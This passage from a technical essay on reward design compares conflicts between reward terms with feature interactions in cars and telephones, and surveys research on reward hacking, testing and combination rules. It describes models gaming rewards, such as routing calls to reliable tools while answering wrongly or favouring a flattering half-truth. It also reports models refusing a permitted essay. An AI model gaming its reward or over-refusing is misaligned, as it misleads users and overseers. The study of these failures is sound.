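Non-monotonicity is a bigger problem for rewards than for telephones, because a new reward term can change the optimal action in any state, whereas call waiting intercepts a particular step of the basic service. A designer can sometimes preserve an old proof by limiting the new term. In the example, guessing loses an average of 0.4 points for correctness. If the designer caps the total look-up penalty at 0.3 per question, looking up the record remains better for any p above zero, because the penalty is always smaller than the average loss from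 guessing. The proof of φ₁ then still holds with the second term, even for databases the designer never considered.

### Comparing rewards over every policy

These checks compare a policy with a list of intents. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a designer can almost never prove the stronger guarantee that raising the composite reward will not lower the true one, whichever policies training passes through.

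They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders by expected total reward, J, and unhackable if no such pair exists. The paper's main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions and to rewards that depend only on the current step. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same expected total.

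A policy's total reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Mixing two policies therefore mixes their totals. A true reward and a proxy, the reward used in its place, can agree on the order of three policies but not on the distances between them.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.4 |
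| Z | 0 | 0 |
| X or Z, chosen by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both rewards rank X above Y and Y above Z, but they disagree about a coin toss between X and Z, which the proxy ranks above Y and the true reward ranks below Y. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies that make a new choice at each step, even though simple mixing does not work for them.

The theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies whose reward is within a fixed distance of the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It also applies if training may move the model only a limited distance from its starting point, provided that the original model gives every action some probability, because the policies near the original then include all small variations on it.

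The theorem implies that a designer cannot prove a composite reward safe in this sense for all policies unless it already ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Leaving out even a minor consideration makes such a proof impossible. The definition is also useless as a filter for pairs of terms, because any two terms that are neither trivial nor equivalent, such as correctness and brevity, rank some policies in opposite orders. The filter would therefore flag every pair a designer would want to use.

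#### When there are only a few policies

The conclusion is weaker for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, then for any true reward there is some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans or skips each of three rooms and earns a true reward of 1 for each room it cleans.

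A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot can't act at random. If it can, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from this proxy, while one that cleans only the kitchen earns 0, even though their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

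A designer choosing among five finished models has a finite set with only ten pairs to compare, so the designer can check whether the composite reward ever reverses the true order. This requires a trustworthy measure of the true reward, such as careful human review, but only for those five models. The theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists for the set, though the designer's own reward may not be one.

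Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It considers even policies that training would probably never find, such as one that would do enormous good but earn little proxy reward. Hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. The researchers recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before release.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a weaker requirement. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training. They call the proxy hackable only if the best policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy does. Suppose the designer of the account assistant cares only about right replies and added the charge merely to prevent waste. With p at 20%, the optimal policy guesses and is right 60% of the time,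 so it does worse than any base model that sometimes looks up the record. With p at 50%, the optimal policy is always right, so the reward is not hackable. This definition allows proofs that the stricter one rules out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, includes a proof that its repaired reward is not hackable in this sense. But such a proof only shows that optimizing the reward leaves people no worse off than the base policy did, which is a low standard if the base policy was poor.

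### Qualities that no term measures

A composite reward can pass every check of its terms and still cause harm to something that no term measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, where a robot's reward omits some of the attributes that people value. People always prefer more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent the robot from increasing them all indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot gains from any resource it can take from an attribute that its reward ignores.

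A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete reward can drive welfare arbitrarily low, as mentioned earlier. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme state must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimizes or on which attributes the designer included.

Their own example is much milder. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Welfare is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and leaves the others at 0, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is limited because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources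 without raising the reward.

One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote that the result depended heavily on the assumption that welfare and resource use rise with every attribute, and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to real reinforcement learning. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about omissions than as a prediction about a particular reward. It also shows that a formal check has to include intents the reward leaves out. An intent such as "the assistant misleads nobody" can go into the model without its own reward term, as F(reply) did, provided that the states record whether the assistant has misled someone.

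Restricting the policy weakens this result too. If the robot is only allowed to reach states in which the omitted attributes keep their original values, and its reward matches people's preferences for the other attributes, every gain in reward is a gain in welfare. But another reviewer pointed out that a robot required to keep the height of a growing tree constant would have to keep cutting it. To apply the restriction, designers would also need to know which attributes they had omitted, and they could then often write a reward term or an intent for each one.

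## Searching for failures in simulated and unfamiliar environments

A model checker can cover every state of a small model, but the software in a self-driving car responds to speeds, distances and weather, which vary continuously. Engineers usually run such software in a simulator instead. They cannot simulate every situation, so they need a way to find those where features interfere with each other, including ones nobody thought of.

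### A search for accidents

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, present FITEST, a program that searches for such situations. They tried it on SafeDrive, a self-driving system from the company IEE with four features:

- Cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.
- Traffic sign recognition stops at stop signs and obeys speed limits.
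- Pedestrian protection brakes for people.
- Emergency braking brakes for other objects.

All four features send commands to the brake and the throttle, and an integration component selects which command to execute. If a pedestrian steps into the road while the car ahead speeds up, cruise control sends a command to accelerate and pedestrian protection sends one to brake. Engineers can resolve this conflict by always giving braking priority. Other conflicts are harder to resolve, such as when a traffic light is about to turn red and the right choice depends on the car's speed, the weather and the distance to the car behind.

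Each test describes a scene, including the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign, and one of ten levels of fog. Most random scenes end safely, and a result of "no accident" does not show how close the scene came to an accident. FITEST therefore gives each test a score that falls as the scene approaches a failure. It calculates a separate score for each combination of a safety requirement, such as "no collision with pedestrians", and a branch of the integration component's rules.

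| Score | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | The integration component did not use this branch of its rules |
| 1 to 2 | It used the branch, but did not replace the responsible feature's command with a less safe one |
| 0 to 1 | It did replace the command, but the car still met the requirement |
| 0 | The car broke the requirement |

Within each range, the score also measures how close the test came to the next stage. For collisions, FITEST converts a distance of d metres between car and pedestrian into d/(d + 1). A scene where the car stops 4 metres away scores 0.8, and one where it stops 25 centimetres away scores 0.2. Both end safely, but the search is more likely to try variations on the second.

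The middle stage separates interactions from ordinary faults. If pedestrian protection never brakes, that feature is faulty, but if it commands 80% braking and the integration component applies 40%, the fault lies in how the features are combined.

Nobody knows in advance which requirement will fail under which rule, so FITEST works on all the pairings at once, as a "many-objective" search:

1. Generate a varied set of random scenes, one for each pairing.
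2. Simulate each scene and calculate its scores.
3. Save any scene that scores 0, and drop that pairing from the search.
4. For each remaining pairing, keep only the scene that came closest.
5. Combine and alter these scenes to make new ones, correct any impossible ones, and return to step 2.

IEE's engineers had already written two alternative sets of rules to resolve the conflicts they knew about, which gave two versions of the system. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran 12-hour searches on each version, 20 with the full score and 20 with each of two simpler scores.

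| What the score measured | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, unsafe replacements and requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

A failure counted as an interaction only if the car broke a requirement with all the features present but met it in the same scene with only the feature responsible for that requirement. Every search exercised every branch of the integration rules, so a test set can cover every branch and still miss most of the interactions.

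The researchers then showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions, said they had not known about them, and found ways to change the rules to fix them. Software can also automate this kind of repair. This is good evidence that the method finds real faults, though the engineers reviewed only four. The simulated road also had just one other car, one pedestrian and one sign. Other failures may remain, even though the searches found little more after 10 hours.

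### How many conditions a failure needs

A simpler testing method works because most software failures depend on only a few conditions. A device with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test. But if every failure depends on at most two settings, engineers need only include every pair of values in some test, and each test covers many pairs.

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small example:

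| Test | Network protocol | Processor | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | IPv4 | Intel | Windows |
| B | IPv4 | AMD | Linux |
| C | IPv6 | Intel | Linux |
| D | IPv6 | AMD | Windows |

The three settings have eight combinations, but these four tests cover every pair of values. Engineers call this t-way testing, where t is the number of settings in each group whose combinations are covered. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo calculate that the device with 20 settings needs at least 100 tests to cover all pairs, and perhaps 20,000 to cover all groups of four.

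They also collected evidence on how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. Of 342 recalls of medical devices controlled by software, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of these faults, and the most complex one required four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six. The 329 error reports analysed from a NASA data system fitted the same pattern.

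*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the American standards institute NIST, calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends testing combinations of four to six values, but notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect. In a NASA program that planned spacecraft operations, testing only pairs of values revealed over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others.

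The rule probably does not extend to the number of reward terms in a conflict. It concerns the number of conditions on a program's inputs, and *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) reproduces the pattern with a model based partly on the branch conditions in code. A weighted sum has no branches, and every term contributes to every total, so small effects from any number of terms can add up, as they did in the invented GPT-4o example.

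The method is more promising for choosing test environments. A designer might list three properties of a prompt: whether the question is easy or hard, whether the user can check the answer, and whether the database is reliable. Four kinds of prompt then cover every pair of values, as in the table. The medicine failure would have appeared with only one of these conditions, a user who cannot check the answer. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on a sequence of events. That includes an agent that takes dozens of steps to complete a task.

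### Training with some of the terms removed

To see how reward terms affect one another, a designer can train a model on different subsets of them. Researchers call this an ablation study. For five terms, a thorough version would include:

| Reward | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Each term alone | 5 |
| Each pair of terms | 10 |
| All terms except one | 5 |
| All five terms | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** |

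Training on every possible subset would take 31 versions. One run of each is rarely enough, because results vary between runs. Verma estimates that it takes about 16 runs per design to establish a difference of 5 percentage points, so the 21 versions would take 336 runs.

A designer needs fewer runs when some terms make sense only alongside a main one, as the search penalties did in Verma's reward. The designer can then train on correctness alone, correctness plus each of the other four terms, the full reward without each of those four, and the full reward. These 10 versions take 160 runs at the same precision. Detecting large effects takes fewer runs, and correlation screening can help the designer choose which pairs to try first.

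The designer then compares the trained models on some measure M of what the reward should achieve. For terms A and B, added to the same basic reward, the size of the interaction is:

I = M(A and B) − M(A) − M(B) + M(neither)

The value of I is zero if the effects of the two terms add together, negative if the combination does worse than the separate effects predict, and positive if it does better.

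Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, report an experiment that fits this formula. They trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions that require several software tools in sequence. To give the weather at the destination of a user's next flight, for example, the model must find the flight, extract the destination and then look up the weather. The reward had four terms:

- Format: a program can read the tool calls.
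- Parsing: the names and arguments in the calls match the tools' specifications.
- Execution: every call runs without an error.
- Correctness: the final answer is right. This term makes up half of the maximum reward.

The researchers kept format and correctness in every version and varied the other two.

| Terms added to format and correctness | Overall accuracy | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
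|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Execution | 63.6% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Parsing | 71.3% | 95.2% | 14.7% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Both | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Only the full reward reached at least 90% at every depth. The interaction between execution and parsing adds about 30 percentage points to overall accuracy, and 90 points on six-step questions, where neither term helped without the other. A designer who looked only for conflicts would have missed this wanted interaction.

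The order of testing also matters. Adding the execution term to the basic reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing it from the full reward lowered accuracy by 27.3 points. A designer who added terms one at a time and kept only those that immediately improved accuracy would have rejected the execution term.

The execution reward seems to have done harm on its own because the model could earn it while giving wrong answers. In the training logs, the model sent most questions to a few "safe" tools that ran reliably. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the parsing reward prevented this by checking the structure of the calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because a well-formed call to an irrelevant tool also earns the parsing reward. Removing a term also changed the relative weights of the others, which may have contributed. The experiment used one model size and one set of reward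 weights. It also never removed the format or correctness terms, so it does not support the paper's broader claim that every component is necessary.

### Searching for a gap between reward and intent

An ablation study compares averages, which a rare failure hardly changes. The designer should also search for situations where the composite reward stays high while a held-out measure of an intent falls. Training never uses a held-out measure, unlike the thumbs-up feedback that OpenAI counted in its A/B test.

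This search could score near misses, as FITEST does. In the medicine example, the acceptable replies outscore the half-truth by 1.2 to 0.9 when users can check the answer. On a question that is slightly harder to check, the half-truth's approval score might rise from 0.2 to 0.4, which cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1. A test that records only which reply wins would give the same result for both questions. A search that measures the lead would rank the second question higher and try others like it, until the half-truth's approval score passed 0.5 and its total was the highest.

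The designer can then apply FITEST's final check by giving the same question to models trained on each term alone. If those models answer acceptably and the model trained on the sum does not, the combination caused the failure. If the model trained only on approval also fails, the approval term caused it.

This search reuses the models from the ablation study, so it needs no further training. Applying the held-out measure takes the most work, especially if people have to judge the answers. A designer could use another model to guide the search, then have people confirm only the failures it finds.

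### Rewards in unfamiliar environments

A search covers only the environments that its designers can generate. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) aims to make a robot cautious in environments that its designer did not imagine. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt, but it later encounters lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight through it.

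Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and not as a complete definition. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by following w̃ in M)

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote, w\* for the weights that express what she wants, M for her test environment, and β for how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w\*, given w̃ and M. Because M contained no lava, Alice's tests would have looked the same whatever the true penalty for lava, so the robot remains uncertain about that penalty.

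The robot then chooses the route with the best worst case. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes 4 steps across lava, and a detour takes 8. If the true penalty for lava could be either 0 or 20, the direct route scores −4 or −24. The detour scores −8 in both cases, so the robot takes it.

The method also helps when two signals agree in testing but disagree later. In another experiment, two sensors identified the terrain correctly during design, but later one sensor classified some cells as the target while the other classified them as grass. The cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors classified as the target. Two reward terms that always agree in testing create the same uncertainty, because the tests cannot show which one the designer should trust when they disagree.

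The robot avoided lava reliably on simple maps, but did much worse when its terrain labels came from a classifier that had never seen lava. The experiments used simulated designers and rewards that were weighted sums. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss good things, such as a pot of gold.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* used the same kind of inference to combine rewards that people had written separately for different environments. In its two main studies, 30 people designed rewards for grid worlds, and 60 designed them for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and participants rated it 84.6% easier. In new environments, the gap between the resulting rewards' performance and the best possible performance was 69.8%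 smaller.

These advantages disappeared when each environment contained only two of the five relevant features, or all five. The time savings were significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. The participants also saw the path that the robot should take, whereas a designer who must balance correctness against approval has to decide what good behaviour is without one.

#### Choosing the next environment

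In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) developed a program that uses uncertainty about a reward to choose what to test next. They tested it on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane, with a reward made of six weighted terms. Each time the designer revises the weights, the program estimates which true weights are still plausible and proposes a new environment that should narrow them down most. The designer looks at how the car behaves there and revises the reward again.

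In a study with 14 robotics experts, this way of choosing environments led to fewer violations of driving rules than choosing them at random or choosing the most crowded roads. Crowded roads tended to repeat problems that the designer had already solved, even though they look like hard tests. A fairly empty road with two other cars did reveal a failure when the car crashed there.

The experts also gave poor ratings to drives that broke none of the seven rules, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. Searches like FITEST could miss such drives because they look only for violations of written requirements. He and Dragan's method doesn't have that limitation, but it still works best when the development environments include everything the car will encounter later.

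*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses an adversary to choose the environments during training. The paper studies goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns the wrong goal even though its reward is right. For example, a mouse is rewarded for finding cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 0.1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training may never correct this behavior.

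The adversary looks for mazes with high regret, which is the best possible reward minus what the mouse earns. It therefore chooses mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward for any later mix of the same mazes.

In the maze experiments, ordinary training taught the mouse to look for the cheese only when about 10% of the mazes had it away from its usual place. The adversarial methods needed 1% or less. These methods were less reliable in a game with keys and chests, where the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training if it had to estimate the best possible score from experience.

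The proof assumes that the reward is right in the unusual mazes, which may not hold for a composite reward. In the medicine example, the half-truth earns the highest possible total, so its regret is zero and maximizing regret would not lead the adversary to that question. If the adversary used a measure of honesty that gave the acceptable replies 1 and the half-truth 0, the regret would be 1 and it would choose the question. The adversary therefore needs some measure of the intent besides the composite reward.

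### Setting written principles against each other

Designers can also look for conflicts between the principles behind a reward. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this for model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had observed in Claude's conversations. Language models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely save 50%, with no caveats.

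Adding variations in which the user leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios. The researchers gave them to 12 models from four companies and rated each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. They used disagreement between the models as a sign that the specifications might be unclear, and found substantial disagreement in more than 70,000 scenarios.

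To check this signal, they had three other language models judge, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. The judges found a problem with all five answers in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. In some of these cases, parts of the specification directly contradicted each other, so no response could satisfy both, as with call waiting and call forwarding. For example, when a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, refusing it went against the principle "assume best intentions", but answering it went against the safety rules.

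Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and one judge flagged 48% while the other two flagged about 36%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, although Zhang and colleagues point out that disagreements between judges can show where the specification is ambiguous.

Searching for disagreement between models also misses failures they all share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers considered a breach of the specification's rule about presenting any point of view. The sample was large but covered less than 3% of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs of values and no groups of three.

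A reward designer has a much smaller task, because five intents make only ten pairs. The designer can write hundreds of requests for each pair and see which intent an existing model gives up, without new training.

### Tests of a model that keeps changing

Even a large set of successful tests leaves most situations untested. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests measuring the share of possible combinations that the tests cover, because nobody has shown that the software works in the rest. A reward designer can measure this share for listed properties of prompts, but not for every answer a model might give.

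The designer has to repeat the tests as training continues, because every training step changes the model. If 3,000 random prompts produce no failures, the designer can be about 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind. Such a result for a telephone exchange stays valid until someone changes the software or its use. But in the earlier calculation with a KL penalty, training raised a bad answer's share from 1 in 1,000 to about 96%. It also helps to train a disposable model for longer than planned, because training is itself a search for answers that the reward overvalues.

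After fixing failures, a reward designer needs tests that the model has not been trained on. An engineer who corrects the integration rules in a car can rerun the old tests, because the car's software does not adapt to them. But a model trained on the prompts it failed may learn to handle those prompts without learning the general lesson, so the designer must keep other prompts in reserve. Likewise, once the measure of honesty becomes a sixth reward term, the model is trained to raise it, and the designer needs a new held-out measure. The full ablation study also grows from 21 versions of the reward to 28.

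## Choosing a rule for combining the terms

When two reward terms conflict, the combination rule determines which answer ranks first. The weighted sum is the usual rule for rewards, but software engineers have used several others to settle conflicts between features. The table below applies five rules to the medicine example, in which A is a blunt but complete answer, B is a friendly referral to a pharmacist and C is a confident half-truth.

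| Rule | Option A | Option B | Option C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | C |
| Strict priority: correctness first, approval only to break ties | First | Third | Second | A |
| Threshold: highest approval among replies with correctness of at least 0.9 | 0.2 | Excluded | Excluded | A |
| The same with a threshold of 0.6 | 0.2 | Excluded | 0.7 | C |
| Minimum of the two scores | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |
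| Gate: approval counts more, the more correct the reply is | 1.146 | 0.310 | 1.027 | A |

### A different rule for each output of a car

Car engineers face the same choice whenever several features try to control the same part of the car. Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, argue that the right rule depends on what the features are trying to control. In their design, each feature requests a value for an output such as acceleration, without knowing which other features exist. A separate module for each output collects the requests and calculates a single value. They wrote rules for 24 features:

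| Output | Order of priority | Rule for requests of equal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Driver, safety features, other features | Lowest |
| Steering | Driver, all features | Average |
| Brake pressure | Safety features, driver, other features | Highest, but the average of the safety requests if the car is swaying |
| Cabin air flow | Air quality, temperature | Highest |
| Warning chime | None | Most urgent |
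| Warning light | None | All of them in turn, strongest first |

The 24 features form 276 pairs, but they controlled only eight outputs. Only six of those outputs received requests from more than one feature, so six rules were enough. An engineer who adds a feature only has to say which category its requests belong to, rather than compare it with the existing 24.

Bocovich and Atlee based the rules on their own understanding of how the features should work together. They aimed to show that engineers could express such rules, so the study is not evidence that these particular rules are safe. The modules also worked independently of each other, although brake pressure affects acceleration. In *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (2016), Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee extended the method to outputs that affect each other and made the results change smoothly over time.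 They tested it in a driving simulator with 15 features and three outputs.

A reward has only one output, the score, but a designer can group terms by the behaviour they affect and choose a rule for each group. For example, Verma's search agent could incur both the cost penalty and the redundancy penalty for one repeated search. A designer could apply only the larger of the two and then add that penalty to the other terms. As with brakes and acceleration, the groups would not be fully independent, because all the terms train the same model.

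### The weighted sum

A weighted sum trades one term against another at a fixed rate. Moving from A to C loses 0.3 in correctness and gains 0.5 in approval, so with equal weights the half-truth scores 0.2 higher. A weighted sum is reasonable when the designer would accept the trade, such as slightly lower accuracy in exchange for much shorter reasoning. It is also easy to calculate and adjust.

The closest counterpart in a car is the average that Bocovich and Atlee use for steering. If one feature steers right because the car has drifted out of its lane, and another steers left because the car is turning too sharply, a moderate turn partly satisfies both. But if two features try to steer around opposite sides of an obstacle, the average steers the car into it, and the half-truth is a compromise of this kind.

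The weights can also give a false impression of how much each term matters. Verma advises designers to measure what each term contributes, because a term whose scores vary widely can dominate the sum even if its weight is small. Suppose the answers to one prompt differ by 0.05 in correctness and by 0.5 in brevity. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.2 on brevity, brevity makes twice as much difference to the total (0.10 against 0.05).

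### Strict priority

Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, ranks answers by the most important term and uses the next term only to break ties. Telephone exchanges used it to choose between forwarding and voice mail. In the medicine example, putting correctness first selects A and putting approval first selects B. Either order avoids the half-truth because it scores highest on neither term.

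Strict priority also solves the problem of scale, because the ranking stays the same if another team's approval scores run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The impossibility result that Simpkins and Isbell discuss means that such a rule must lack some other property, and strict priority lacks the guarantee that no single term always decides.

When correctness scores are continuous, exact ties are rare, so a rule that uses approval only to break ties loses most of the information in the approval scores. A reply with 0.91 for correctness and 0.1 for approval would beat one with 0.90 and 1.0, even if the difference of 0.01 is only noise in the grader. Rounding correctness to the nearest tenth would make these replies tie and let approval decide. Rounding also allows the priority to be written as a weighted sum. If correctness moves in steps of 0.1 and approval runs from 0 to 1, any weight above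 10 on correctness ensures that approval only breaks ties.

Group-relative training can still give the lower-ranked term too much influence. Suppose the model gives two answers to a question that is too hard for it. Both score 0 for correctness, but one scores 0.2 for approval and the other 0.3. The more flattering answer, which scored 0.3, gets an advantage of +0.71 and the other gets −0.71, the same advantages they would get if one were right and the other wrong. So on hard questions, the model may learn mostly from the term the designer ranked last.

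Bocovich and Atlee also object that strict priority applies the winning feature's action in full and ignores the others, even when a compromise would work. Engineers must also find a place in the order for every new feature. Five reward terms have 120 possible orders, and the best order may differ between situations. In the table of car outputs, for example, the driver has priority for acceleration but safety features have priority for braking.

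### Repairing a list of rules automatically

Self-driving cars often use a more detailed kind of priority list, in which each rule has a condition and the car follows the first rule whose condition holds. Such lists grow long and contain mistakes. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) present ARIEL, a program that fixes the mistakes, in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*. They tried it on two self-driving systems, each with 204 rules and the same four features as SafeDrive.

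In one failure, the car was following a faster car when it reached a 50 km/h speed limit sign. The rule for cruise control came before the rule for traffic signs, so the car kept up with the other car and broke the limit. ARIEL swapped the two rules and changed a distance threshold so that the car would start to slow down before it reached the sign.

ARIEL finds such repairs by trial and error:

1. Simulate each test and score every safety requirement from −1 to 1, where zero or less is a violation and lower scores are worse.
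2. Identify the rules in force at the moment of each failure, and give the most severe failures the most weight.
3. Alter a suspect rule by changing a threshold, changing an operator or moving the rule to another place in the list.
4. Run the tests again, and keep the new list unless an earlier one does at least as well on every requirement and better on one.
5. Repeat until a list passes every test.

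One system failed four of its nine tests and the other failed two of seven. ARIEL repaired all the failures in all 20 runs on each system, taking an average of five hours for the first and 11 for the second. The best alternative, a random search that made several changes at once, repaired everything within a 16-hour limit in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second. Genetic programming, a common method for repairing software, never succeeded. It evaluates a population of candidates in each round, and running the tests on one candidate took 20 to 30 minutes.

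The engineers who had built the systems understood the repairs and said they could not have found them by hand. They had nearly always suggested adding a new rule for each failure, which makes the list harder to maintain. ARIEL cannot add a rule, so it can't repair a failure that needs one. It also measures success with the same few tests that guide the search, so the repaired cars could still fail in other scenes.

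A designer could repair a reward in much the same way, using pairs of answers that people have already ranked. This would be far quicker, because the graders have already scored the answers and recalculating the totals with new weights takes a fraction of a second. But the search would have the same limitation as ARIEL. In the medicine example, no weights rank both A and B above C, so the designer would have to add a term or change the rule. Even a reward that ranked every listed pair correctly might still favour some bad answer that turns up later in training.

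### A constraint with a threshold

A threshold turns a term into a requirement. It excludes answers that score below it, and the remaining terms determine which of the other answers wins. In the medicine example, any correctness threshold above 0.7 excludes the half-truth, but any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.7 lets it win. A designer who has never seen a reply like C cannot know to set the threshold above 0.7.

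The rules in self-driving cars depend on thresholds too. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues describe a rule that activates pedestrian protection only when a pedestrian is within a certain distance and a collision is near. If the threshold distance is too short, the car brakes too late. Engineers can test different values in a simulator, and ARIEL does this automatically, but a threshold that works in familiar scenes may still be wrong in a new one.

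A threshold prevents one term from compensating for a serious failure on another, but still lets the designer trade off the terms above that level. However, extra correctness above the threshold adds nothing to the reward. With a threshold of 0.9, a reply that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval beats A, which has a perfect correctness score. Training therefore tends to push answers down towards the threshold, so the designer should leave a margin for grader errors. Below the threshold, the model may get no signal about which failures are closer to success.

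Thresholds work best for intents with a natural dividing line. If a separate grader can detect misleading replies, a threshold on the grader's score excludes C, however high C's other scores are. A and B then tie at 1.2 under the equal sum, which is right because both are acceptable.

### The minimum

The minimum rule gives each answer the lower of its two scores. The half-truth wins by 0.7 to 0.2, a larger margin than under the sum. Even a poor reply that scored 0.3 on both terms would beat A and B, although its sum would be half of theirs. A designer who switches to the minimum to stop the terms from compensating for each other may therefore make this kind of conflict worse.

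Taking the minimum works for acceleration in Bocovich and Atlee's design because the lowest requested acceleration is usually the most cautious one. That reasoning doesn't apply to scores, since an answer with two middling scores may not be cautious.

The minimum does make sense when every term measures something the system cannot do without. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to train a controller for a tokamak, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The controller has to raise the plasma's current and density, give it the right shape and detach it from the inner wall. A plasma with a perfect current is little use if its shape is wrong. The researchers chose the rule because a weighted sum would let the controller sacrifice one target for another.

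They use a smooth version of the minimum, a weighted average in which low scores get most of the weight:

R = Σ wₖrₖ, where wₖ = exp(−5rₖ) / Σ exp(−5rⱼ)

For option A, correctness gets 1.8% of the weight and approval gets 98.2%, so the reward is 0.214, close to the true minimum of 0.2. Option C's reward is still 0.7.

This formula can give a worse answer a higher reward than one that is better on one term and equal on the other. If A's correctness falls from 1.0 to 0.8, its reward rises from 0.214 to 0.228, because the weight on correctness rises from 1.8% to 4.7% and pulls the average up. Another smooth minimum, −⅕ ln of the average of exp(−5r), avoids this defect. It gives 0.335 to the original A and 0.329 to the less correct version.

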